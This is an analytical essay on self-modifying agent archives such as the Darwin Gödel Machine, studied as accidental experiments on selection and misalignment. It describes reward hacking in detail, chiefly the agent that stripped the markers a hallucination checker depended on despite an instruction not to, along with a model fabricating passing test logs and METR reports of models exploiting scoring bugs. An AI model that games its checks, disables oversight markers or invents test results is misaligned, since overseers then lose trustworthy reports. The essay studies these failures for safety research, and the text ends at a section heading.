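# Self-modifying agent archives as unplanned experiments on selection and misalignment

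## What an agent archive is and how it resembles an evolution experiment

An agent archive is a growing store of AI agents or computer programs that records each entry's score and the entry it came from. The system running the archive picks one entry as a parent, a language model rewrites the parent's code, and a test scores the new version, which may then join the archive and become a parent itself. Several research groups built such systems in the mid-2020s to produce better coding agents and algorithms, and they mostly succeeded. They also found that some high-scoring variants had cheated the test. Because of these variants, the archives interest people who study misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that serves some end other than the one its developers intended.

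### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To fix a bug in a large codebase, it also needs software that shows it the right files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and decides when to stop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind today's chatbots) coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Some papers call the scaffold a harness.

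In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Σ stands for the scaffold, the code around the model. Training changes θₜ to θₜ₊₁. Rewriting the scaffold changes Σₜ to Σₜ₊₁ and leaves θ unchanged, so the model is frozen.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), probably the best-known agent archive, changes only Σ. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started the archive with a single, deliberately plain coding agent that had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. Its descendants acquired better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing their own candidate solutions. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the cause of the improvement is in code that a person can read.

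### Variation, inheritance and differential reproduction

Biologists expect selection to change a population when three conditions hold: its members vary, offspring inherit their parents' traits at least roughly, and some of those traits affect how many offspring a member leaves (differential reproduction). For example, if a few of the bacteria in a dish with a little antibiotic happen to be resistant, the population meets all three conditions, and before long most of the bacteria are resistant.

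In an agent archive, variation comes from the proposer, the language model or agent that writes the next variant. Each child inherits its parent's full code plus an edit, so a trait passes down the line until a later edit removes it. Differential reproduction comes from the scorer, the benchmark, program or judge that grades each variant, because high scorers are more likely to be chosen as parents. In the DGM, low scorers can also become parents, and agents are never removed from the archive. A trait can therefore become common there only by appearing in more children, and finding one agent that games its scorer is not alone evidence that selection favoured it.

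Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explicitly compare AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to evolution. They describe a population of programs, a language model that "mutates" the better ones, and an evaluator that serves as the fitness function. But they add that these mutations "are not random character flips". This differs from biology, where mutations arise without regard to whether they would help. A language model proposing changes works from the parent's code and often the parent's test results, and much of what it writes comes from its own training, not the archive. So a trait might become common because the model keeps proposing it, with little influence from the score.

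The systems differ most in what serves as the proposer. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) uses a fixed meta-agent, which designs other agents. The DGM has no separate designer, and each coding agent rewrites itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the problem-solver and the designer into one editable program, so the method of making edits can also be edited. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a group of Gemini models rewrites code that a user supplies.

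| System | What varies | Who proposes the edits | What scores them | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The design of an agent | A fixed meta-agent | A target benchmark | Earlier designs and their results, which inform the next round |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own codebase, around a frozen model | The parent agent, following an instruction from a fixed procedure | Coding benchmarks (SWE-bench or Polyglot) | Every child that compiles and can still edit code |
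| AlphaEvolve | Programs, not agents | Gemini models outside the evolving program | An evaluation function that the user writes | Promising programs, with their scores |
| Hyperagents | One program holding a task agent and a meta agent | The parent's own meta agent, itself editable | Results on tasks such as coding, paper review and robotics | The variants generated so far, with their evaluations |

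AlphaEvolve differs from the other systems here because it evolves programs rather than agents, such as a rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre or a search procedure for a geometry problem. The models that write these programs are not part of them and do not change as the programs evolve. When a program games its scorer, that is evidence about what a search does with a flawed scorer, and only indirect evidence about how an agent behaves.

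The last column matters to anyone using an archive as evidence, because it determines what is left to examine. The DGM discards children that cannot edit code but keeps weak ones that can. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an application of AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, describes a stricter filter that returns only top-ranked correct programs to the database, which therefore holds few of the unsuccessful variants.

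### From proof to benchmark score

The idea of machines that rewrite themselves is older than language models, and much of its history concerns who or what judges the rewrites. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as editable code and generated and tested new ones. According to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules.

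Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to replace the human judge with a mathematical proof. A Gödel machine begins with a program, *p*, that contains an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. It also holds a set of axioms describing the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

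*u* = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) ], given the current state of the machine and its environment.

The searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and candidate proofs. It carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching to the new code now gives higher utility than leaving *p* as it is. Leaving *p* as it is includes continuing the search and perhaps finding a better rewrite later, so the machine will not accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources.

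Because of this requirement, the machine may make very few changes. Schmidhuber cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The machine must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and a real machine with limited time and memory must ignore many more. Zhang and colleagues give a practical version of the objection in their paper on the DGM. Even a tool that runs tests may not help a coding agent, because its value depends on the task and on how the agent's model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody can prove in advance that the tool will help, so the DGM makes the edit, runs the new agent on a benchmark and counts the tasks it solves. Zhang and colleagues compare this to biological evolution, which also tries variants without checking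 them first.

Replacing proofs with benchmark scores narrows the guarantee from every situation the axioms describe to the tasks in the benchmark. The older design would still have been open to the trouble that follows, because the proof guarantees only a rise in *u*, which someone has to choose.

### Scores as proxies

A benchmark score is a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure in place of one they can't. Zhang and colleagues' "key assumption" is that a better benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify. In *Hyperagents*, they criticize the second link, from coding ability to self-modification. Coding skill helps an agent edit its own code because both are coding, but an agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at rewriting itself. The link from score to coding ability gets less attention, although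 most of the cheating happens there.

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Once people start using a measure to guide decisions, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. Suppose competent staff at a call centre tend to have shorter calls, so the centre starts rating everyone on how short their calls are. Some staff then learn to cut off callers with difficult problems, and the average call gets shorter while the service gets worse.

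The same thing can happen with no people in the loop. Georgiev and colleagues explain program search with a puzzle in which the goal is to join as many pairs of 50 points as possible with lines, without creating a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. A natural score counts the lines and subtracts λ points for each forbidden shape. The best allowed answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines. Joining any two unconnected points of that graph adds one line but creates one triangle and six four-line loops, so the score changes by 1 − 7λ. If λ is 1, the extra line lowers the score by 6. If λ is 0.1, it raises the score by 0.3, so a search will keep the forbidden graph and build on it because someone chose a penalty that looked harmless but was too small.

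Gaming means raising the score without doing what the scorer was meant to measure. Papers also call it reward hacking or objective hacking. The term covers both the illegal graph and an agent that tampers with its own test, and it applies whether or not there is any intent to cheat.

Researchers usually guard against misleading scores by splitting their tasks into a search set, whose scores steer the search, and a held-out set, which they keep back to test the result. This split is good at exposing an agent that has overfitted to the search tasks, but much less effective against one that exploits the scorer, because the same scorer usually marks both sets.

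### Model organisms, planned and unplanned

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the fruit fly or the mouse, that researchers study because it is easier to handle than the one they ultimately care about. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal that a team at the AI company Anthropic posted in August 2023, applied the term to AI. The team argued that researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, above all models that deceive the people training them. It proposed building model organisms of misalignment, which are small, contained AI systems deliberately made to show a misaligned trait so that researchers can study where the trait comes from and what removes it.

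The team had two scientific uses in mind. Researchers could vary the training conditions to map when a failure appears. They could also check whether a proposed safety technique detects the trait or trains it away, because they would have put the trait in the model themselves and would know it was there. The team also had a political aim. If the risks turned out to be real, solid demonstrations might persuade laboratories and governments to act together.

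One of the suggested experiments resembles what later appeared in agent archives. Researchers would take a model that writes and runs code, give it access to the function that computes its reward, train it to maximise whatever that function returns, and check whether it learns to overwrite the function.

The proposal also ranks demonstrations of bad behaviour by how realistic they are. In the least realistic, a model behaves badly because someone prompted or trained it to. At the next level, the behaviour appears in a setup chosen to make it likely, then under normal training, and finally despite the developers' efforts to prevent it. The team planned to begin with heavy "spoonfeeding" and reduce it over time. One commenter under *Model Organisms of Misalignment* objected that experiments with any spoonfeeding are not very informative, because the interesting question is what a model does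 without it. The proposal partly concedes this, noting that a trait researchers plant may arise by a different mechanism from one that develops by itself, and a remedy for the first may fail on the second.

An archive built for performance avoids much of that objection. Its developers wanted higher scores and didn't plant any trait, so any gaming they find arose during ordinary development. That would place the archive in the upper half of the scale, although the scale is about training models and most of these archives don't train any.

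The archive also records ancestry. Each child is its parent plus an edit, so an investigator can in principle trace a variant's lineage, the chain of parents and edits behind it, back to the edit where the trait first appeared. The investigator can then see how that edit changed the score and count the descendants that carried the trait. Biologists put a lot of work into keeping a record like this. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, which began in 1988, researchers freeze samples at regular intervals so that they can later thaw an ancestor and compare it with its descendants. An agent archive already keeps its ancestors, because they may be used as parents again.

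It is less clear how much the gaming in these archives adds to what was already known. The Anthropic team wrote in 2023 that good examples of reward hacking already existed for reward functions with fairly obvious flaws. The team wanted to study a different failure, in which models behave badly only when no one is watching.

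## How the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents, edits them and keeps the results

The DGM's agents can rewrite their own code, but not the outer program that draws the parents, runs the tests and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept that program fixed because of their computing budget, and they suggest that later work could let agents rewrite it. An agent can therefore influence how many offspring it leaves only through its score and the number of children it already has.

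Each run lasted 80 iterations, and each iteration produced one new agent. Two iterations ran at a time on SWE-bench, and four on Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter exercises in six programming languages. On SWE-bench, the agents used Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to edit themselves and to take the test. On Polyglot, they still edited themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took the test with OpenAI's o3-mini, which allowed faster iterations.

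### Choosing a parent

Every agent in the archive has a score *a*, the share of benchmark tasks it solved, and a count *n* of its working children, meaning children that can still edit code. The outer program turns these two numbers into a weight *w*:

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (*a* − 0.5)))

*h* = 1 / (1 + *n*)

*w* = *s* × *h*

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. The term *s* rewards performance. It follows an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1, reaching 0.5 at a score of 0.5. The term *h*, a novelty bonus, favours agents with few children. It halves an agent's weight after one working child and cuts it to a third after two.

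Zhang and colleagues describe parent selection as roughly proportional to performance, but *s* rises faster than that over the range where most of their agents scored. The first agent scored 0.20, which gives an *s* of 0.047. An agent at 0.50 has an *s* of 0.5, so two and a half times the score brings more than ten times the weight. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 3%, so inflating a score helps a weak agent more than a strong one.

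Suppose an honest agent scores 0.30, and another agent of the same ability has found a trick that inflates its score to 0.80. Neither has any children yet. The honest agent has an *s* of about 0.119 and the gaming agent about 0.953, so the gaming agent is eight times as likely to become a parent. In an archive of twenty of these honest agents and one gaming agent, the gaming agent would get 29% of the draws, compared with 5% if the program ignored scores and picked at random.

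Its novelty bonus then shrinks with each working child. After seven, its *h* is 1/8 and its weight has fallen to 0.119, level with that of a childless honest agent. This would take about fourteen draws at the rate seen in the main SWE-bench run, because broken children don't count and only about half of the children in that run could still edit code.

But each child that inherits the trick also scores 0.80 and starts with no children, which gives it a weight of 0.953. If all seven inherit it, the family's combined weight is about 6.8, which is 57 times that of the childless honest agent. Honest children also start with no children, so the bonus itself doesn't favour the gaming family. An honest parent with seven childless honest children would have one eighth of the gaming family's combined weight. The bonus limits how often any one agent reproduces, but it doesn't reduce the trick's eight-to-one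 advantage.

According to the paper's main text, every agent has a non-zero chance of becoming a parent, but the detailed formula excludes agents that score exactly 1.0, presumably because the next step works from failed tasks and they have none. An agent that uses a trick to pass every test therefore leaves no descendants. If the trick fails on one task out of sixty, the agent can still become a parent. It scores 0.983, and its *s* is 0.992, close to the maximum.

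The rule that bars agents with perfect scores from becoming parents made no difference in the main runs, because no agent came near a perfect score. But it could mislead someone who uses an archive to study selection. An agent that gets a perfect score by gaming the benchmark stays in the archive with no offspring, so the trick looks like a handicap, even though the rule excluded the agent because the trick worked so well.

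### Diagnosis and the edit

The paper's main text describes a parent agent that analyzes its own test logs and chooses what to improve, but in the experiments a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them, and they see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do this itself.

The outer program sends o1 the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed. The record contains the bug report, a log of the agent's actions, the patch it submitted (its proposed changes to the code), the benchmark's private tests and their results. The prompt includes an instruction to propose a single plan that would improve the agent's coding in general, and a warning against building in details of any particular project. o1 summarises the log, lists possible improvements, picks one and explains how to implement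 it. It then writes up the plan in the form of an issue filed against the agent's code.

The parent receives this issue and works on it as it would on any other coding task, except that the code it edits is a copy of its own. This step is self-improving because a parent that has inherited a better editing tool uses that tool to write its child. The ideas come from o1, which is the same at iteration 80 as at iteration 1. The proposer therefore consists of two models, and only the one that edits the code runs inside a scaffold that evolves.

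Because o1 works from failures, the edits target tasks that the parent got wrong. If an agent passes a task by a trick, there is no failed log for o1 to diagnose. o1 could still detect the trick in the agent's code, but the prompt contains no instruction to look for one.

Six edits lead from the first agent to the best one on SWE-bench:

1. The agent checks that its patch changes at least one file other than a test file, and tries again if not, up to three attempts in all.
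2. Its viewing tool can show a range of lines, where before it showed the whole file.
3. Its editing tool replaces one exact piece of text. The original tool could only overwrite the whole file.
4. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part and carries on.
5. It produces up to three candidate patches and runs the project's existing tests on each. A language model then picks the best.
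6. It shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results before asking for another, and it calls on the model to choose only when the top candidates tie.

All six are ordinary engineering, and none interferes with the benchmark. The third produced agent 24, which became the base for a large share of the later agents. Twice in this lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, a child scored worse than its parent, but its descendants later overtook both. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some of the weaker ancestors introduced features that made later breakthroughs possible.

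### Scoring and admission

A SWE-bench task gives the agent a real bug report and the project's code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests check whether the agent's patch works. Running these tasks is expensive, so the outer program scores each child in stages and tests the promising ones on more tasks.

Every child begins with 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it can edit code at all. If it can, it gets 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200. Selection depends mostly on the first 60 tasks, which come from two projects: 35 from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, which generates documentation. About three quarters of the full 200 are Django tasks, although the whole benchmark draws on twelve projects.

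A score on 60 tasks is also noisy, because the model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent that solves 30% on average could score 24% on one run and 36% on another by chance alone. The formula above would give it almost three times as much weight after the lucky run as after the unlucky one, so a good part of the selection in any single draw may be due to luck.

A trick that raises an agent's score is in its code, so its children inherit the trick and score higher too. They don't inherit a lucky score, because each child takes the tests itself and will probably fall back towards the average. Over several generations, chance differences should average out, while even a modest trick keeps raising scores.

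After scoring, the outer program adds the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 children (51.3%) met this rule. The rule doesn't check for cheating, so whether a cheating agent spreads depends almost entirely on which agents are drawn as parents.

Zhang and colleagues have put the model logs from the paper's experiments online, so people can check them for cheating. During a run, the agents work in isolated environments with strict time limits. The team warns anyone who reuses the code that agents may behave destructively through lack of skill or misalignment, though it thinks overtly malicious actions are highly unlikely.

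### What the runs achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. This roughly matched OpenHands, a human-designed agent that solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. OpenHands was then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had verified.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three cut-down versions of the system, each of which removes or changes one component (an ablation):

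| Version | What changes | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Nothing | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | The first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy selection | The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without self-improvement, scores rose early and then levelled off. In that version, 32.5% of the children could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Evolved agents apparently produce broken children less often than the original agent does. This may explain part of the 11-point gap in scores, because the full system had 41 working children to build on and the other had 26.

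The greedy version follows the score so closely that it cannot return to a weaker agent that might have led to better ones. It would also be the version most exposed to gaming, since an agent with an inflated top score would become the parent of every later child until another agent scored higher.

The version without an archive always edits the latest agent that still works, so scores don't influence which agent reproduces. o1 still diagnosed failures and the agents still edited themselves, but the score on SWE-bench rose by only three points. This suggests that well-aimed edits achieve little without selection for the better ones. However, this version also replaces a branching population with a single line of descent, so the effect of removing selection can't be isolated. With a single line, a bad edit burdens every later agent, and the search can't return to an earlier ancestor.

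The differences between versions are large, but there is limited evidence that they would recur. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A gap of eight to ten points is well outside that spread. They don't report the same check for the reduced versions or for SWE-bench, where the spread might be wider because the model and tasks are different.

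Cost is the likely reason, since a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot. Every version in the comparison had the same number of iterations, but the full system cost more than twice as much on SWE-bench as the versions without self-improvement or without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. Some of the extra cost comes from the full system's success, because its better agents use more computation per task than the first agent did.

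Polyglot also gives some idea of how much the search scores overstate the best agent's performance. That agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to guide the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. More than half of the 24-point gain therefore held on the full benchmark. The rest probably came from a mix of some fitting to the 50 tasks and luck, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. SWE-bench has no equivalent figure, because the 200 tasks behind the 50.0% score include the 60 used to guide the search.

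### Private tests in the diagnosis prompt

o1 reads the same private tests that are later used to score the child, so information from them could leak into the child's code. The child never sees the tests while doing a task, but o1 could put something it learned from a test into its plan, and the parent could write it into the child's code. The child could then pass a task it would otherwise have failed.

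In the crudest version, the child would contain ready-made answers to particular bugs. Each answer would add 1.7 percentage points to the score on the 60 tasks. For an agent scoring 0.20, that would raise its selection weight by about 17%, and its children would inherit the answer.

Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility. They inspected the logs and the agents' edits by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests. They also argue that the improvements often carried over to other models and tasks, which memorised answers could not have done. The best agent's code supports their conclusion, since none of its six edits refers to Django, Sphinx or any specific bug.

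Both arguments work better against crude leakage than subtle leakage. Reading the edits can catch blatant leakage, and it is how the team caught an agent that removed the markers its scorer depended on. It is less likely to catch a rule that sounds general but happens to suit the tests, such as o1's advice on wording error messages, which it based on what Django's tests check for. Success on other tasks shows that much of the improvement was real, but a few points could still have come from leakage. Taking the diagnoses from one set of tasks and the scores from another would have prevented most of this leakage, but it would have required running more tasks.

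### Faults in the benchmark

The DGM's scores also depend on the quality of SWE-bench's tests. The team used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that they judged fair. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and problems that models had already seen in training.

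For the first, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Even if every problem outside the audit is sound, that is one in six of the whole benchmark.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that require details missing from the bug report. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those in the bug report. For example, one bug report describes a single error in a mathematical function, but the original programmer fixed three errors and the tests cover all three.

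Faulty tests lower every agent's score, so they don't obviously favour one honest agent over another. But they do favour an agent that gets the detail missing from the bug report elsewhere, which could be from the private tests, by the route above, or from the model's memory.

To look for such memories, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID.

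OpenAI illustrates such memories with four problems, three from Django and one from the astronomy library Astropy. All four are among the DGM's 200 tasks. They are in the last 140, which only the strongest agents attempted, so they matter more for the final score of 50.0% than for the choice of most parents.

OpenAI tested newer models than the one in the DGM, so we can't tell from its audit what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorised. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models in general had been trained on SWE-bench, which is partly why they added Polyglot, a less well-known benchmark. Memorisation alone can't explain the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, because the first agent used the same frozen model. It might explain part of the rise if better tools helped the model turn a partly memorised fix into a working patch.

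Other evaluators have also lost confidence in the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and has since audited it in a similar way.

The faulty tests make the DGM's leakage problem worse. OpenAI found them among problems that a strong model kept failing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older and weaker, probably failed most of the same problems, and the DGM sends failures to o1. Some of the logs that o1 received may therefore have come from agents that had fixed the bug correctly. In those cases, o1 would have been given a sound patch, a test that wrongly rejected it and an instruction to find a way to improve the agent. Better tools or a better workflow would rarely help an agent pass such a test, but the name of the missing function, copied from the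 private test, might be enough.

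## The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its own error markers

The best-documented case of gaming in an agent archive comes from a smaller DGM run, which Zhang and colleagues describe in an appendix to their paper. They wanted to stop the agent's language model from claiming to have run tests that it had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scorer used to detect these false claims.

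### Invented test results

To run a command, a coding agent's model writes a request in a fixed format, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the output to the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found that when the conversation had become very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to write both the command and a plausible output itself, as ordinary text. That text contained no request in the required format, so the scaffold ran nothing. Researchers call this kind of fabrication a hallucination.

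In the paper's example, the agent was working on the part of Django that opens a PostgreSQL database. The model said it would run the relevant tests but instead made up a log in which all six passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had supposedly verified and attributed the suspicious speed to the tests only simulating the database program.

Sakana AI also notes that the fake log becomes part of the conversation, so the agent later treats its patch as having passed. The company calls these fabrications an example of the DGM hacking its reward function, which seems wrong for the main runs. SWE-bench's hidden tests grade the patch regardless of what the agent wrote about its own testing, so an invented pass doesn't raise the agent's score, and it may leave in place a bug that a real test would have caught. The fabrications look more like a weakness of the frozen model, which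 every agent in the archive shares.

### The run to stop the inventions

Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM a new scorer and ran it for 150 iterations. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because the team thought an agent that invents tool calls on one task would probably do so on others. The other settings matched the main experiments, so o1 still planned each edit and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried it out.

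An agent could earn up to two points on each of the three tasks, and its score was the average. It earned up to one point for a log free of invented tool calls. It could earn the second only after that, and only if the model used a tool every time the scaffold called it. The second point presumably guards against agents that avoid inventing tool calls by hardly using tools.

To detect faked tool calls, the team had the scaffold write markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A model that fakes a call tends to imitate the record of one too. The invented log in the Django example has labels for the tool's name, input and result, as a real record does. A checking function therefore searched the model's own text for the markers. Only the scaffold was supposed to write them, so finding one there meant that the model had faked a call.

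The team hid the checking functions from the agent during self-modification and instructed it not to change the markers. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's main file, `coding_agent.py`, which the agent was free to edit, so only the instruction protected that code.

### Node 96 and node 114

Zhang and colleagues single out two agents, node 96 and node 114, named for their places in the archive's family tree. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score of the run. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls so that the agent could more reliably detect calls the model had invented. Later agents in the lineage tried remedies such as deleting an invented call from the model's output after establishing that no tool had run.

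The team counts node 96 as a partial solution without gaming. That seems fair, although deleting the fake test results also removes what the checker looks for. The deletion helps by keeping those results out of the conversation, so the agent can't go on to rely on them. But it doesn't make the model run the tests, so the agent still needs some way to notice that they haven't been run.

If the scorer gave only whole points, the 1.67 must come from full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Node 96 would then have passed the check for invented calls on all three tasks and lost its one point for failing to use a tool every time. Three tasks are weak evidence that the problem was solved, though, because an agent that still invented calls on one task in five would invent none on three independent tasks about half the time.

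Node 114 scored 2.0, the maximum, after only two modifications to the first agent, but Zhang and colleagues report that it had not solved the problem. Its number suggests that it appeared about three quarters of the way through the run, so the outer program must have chosen a very early agent as its parent.

The edit that produced node 114 changed how the agent records its tool calls. The old code wrote a marker next to each of four items: the tool's name, its input, its result and the model's reply to that result. The new code put the name, input and result in one entry under the plain label `tool_invocation`, and the reply in another called `tool_response`. The log still held the same information, without the markers.

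The checker was still searching the model's text for the old markers. The log no longer contained any, so the model had none to copy. If it invented a tool call, it would imitate the new labels or make up its own, and the checker would find nothing. The scorer counted that as good behaviour and gave full marks. It also gave the second point, so that part of the scorer evidently didn't need the markers.

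A simple precaution would have exposed the edit. Before looking for copied markers, the checker could have confirmed that each real tool call had left markers in the log, and given a score of zero if any call had not. Keeping the logging code where the agent couldn't edit it would have been safer still.

Anyone who picked the top-scoring agent at the end of the run would have picked node 114. Zhang and colleagues report no other agent scoring above 1.67, so by their account 150 iterations produced no agent that reached a perfect score legitimately.

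### Whether the edit was deliberate

The Decoder's news article *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reports that the system "deliberately" removed the markers. The article lists the paper, the company's post and the released code as its sources, but the paper doesn't call the removal deliberate. Zhang and colleagues write that the agent removed the markers despite instructions and so bypassed the check. Elsewhere, they report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in any of the agents.

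The edit looks like routine tidying. One of its comments reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", a change programmers often make because other code can process structured records more easily. The edit kept all the information in the log. It may even have been a sincere attempt to fix the problem, since a model might be less likely to imitate a record in a different format. Node 96's ancestors also began by reworking the logs, and no one accuses them of cheating.

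However, the comment rules out the most innocent explanation, that the model never noticed the markers. The model knowingly replaced them, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The printed edit also contains nothing else that would stop the model from inventing tool calls. Although the team had hidden the checking functions, the instruction not to touch the markers strongly hinted that something depended on them.

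Even so, knowingly replacing the markers was deliberate evasion only if the model also expected the change to raise its score, and nothing in the printed edit shows that it did. The friendly comment doesn't rule out evasion, because a model trying to evade the check could also describe its edit as tidying.

The instruction might also have been ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues paraphrase it as an instruction not to change the special tokens, meaning the markers. The edit printed in the paper leaves the definitions of the markers unchanged but stops the agent from writing the markers to the log. A model that read the instruction narrowly could have treated this edit as compliant, although it plainly defeats the instruction's purpose.

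Intent is also harder to judge because o1 planned the edit and may have proposed the structured log. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have removed the markers because its task description called for a new format. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether o1 also received the instruction about the markers, or whether they hid the checking functions from o1 as well as from the agent. o1 may have proposed the new format without knowing about the prohibition, and Claude may have given the plan more weight than the prohibition, in which case neither model necessarily intended to deceive anyone.

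Some evidence that could separate the two explanations may already exist, and the rest would be fairly easy to produce:

| Evidence | If the edit was careless or a sincere attempt | If the edit was deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|
| o1's plan for node 114 | Recommends better logs for some engineering reason | Connects the markers to detection or to the score |
| Claude's messages while editing | Overlook the instruction or misread it | Mention the check and remove the markers anyway |
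| Many repeats of the edit, some with markers that have no effect on the score | Claude removes both kinds of marker about equally often | Claude removes the markers more often when the score depends on them |

The repeats would be the strongest of these, because they would measure what the models do without relying on what the models write about it. Researchers could start again from node 114's actual parent, which is still in the archive, and read the result from the new code without running any benchmark tasks. To make the comparison fair, they would have to word the instruction identically in both versions and tell the models what the markers do in each.

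Neither the paper nor the company's post quotes o1's plan or Claude's messages for node 114, but these may already be public, because the logs that Zhang and colleagues put online should include this run. Zhang and colleagues also promise in the paper to provide the prompts and the full set of code changes. OpenAI didn't give users o1's full reasoning, but the records could still show whether the idea came from o1 and whether Claude ever mentioned the instruction.

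METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* gives an example of better evidence on this point. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found models exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting a task's setup to get impossibly high scores. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked. A model's later answer can't establish why it cheated, but it does rule out simple ignorance of what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues do not report asking o1 or Claude such questions about node 114.

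### Gaming when the checker was visible

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent because they found that gaming occurred "more frequently" when it could see them. This is probably the best hint in the paper that some of the gaming was a response to the scorer. An agent that breaks a check by accident isn't using knowledge of how the check works, so such accidents should be about as common whether or not it can see the functions.

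The agent might also have produced the same result by accident. Its task was to reduce invented tool calls, so if it could see the code for detecting them, it might well have tried to improve that code and broken it in the process. This could have happened only if the agent could also edit the functions it could see, which the paper leaves unclear.

For this comparison, the team doesn't report how many runs it made with the functions visible, how many edits gamed the score in each condition, or what those edits did. Three gaming edits in one run and one in another would fit the description and could easily be chance. Repeating the run would not have been very expensive compared with the main experiments. At the same cost per task, testing 150 agents on three tasks each would cost about $2,600, plus the cost of writing the edits.

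Hiding the checker makes it harder for a model to design an edit that fools it, but an edit that fools it by accident gets the same high score. If node 114's edit was careless, it is an example of this.

### Whether node 114 had descendants

Node 114 probably had no descendants. The paper's text mentions none, and the DGM's rule against choosing agents with perfect scores as parents would have excluded it.

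The rule was written for scores between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to a scale that runs to 2. If they halved the scores, node 114 had 1.0 and couldn't reproduce, while node 96 had about 0.83 and could. If they used the scores unchanged, the rule excluded both agents. Either way, node 114 couldn't reproduce for the rest of the run.

So the archive records how this trick arose, but probably not how it fared against honest agents, which limits what the case can show about selection.

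### One documented case or several

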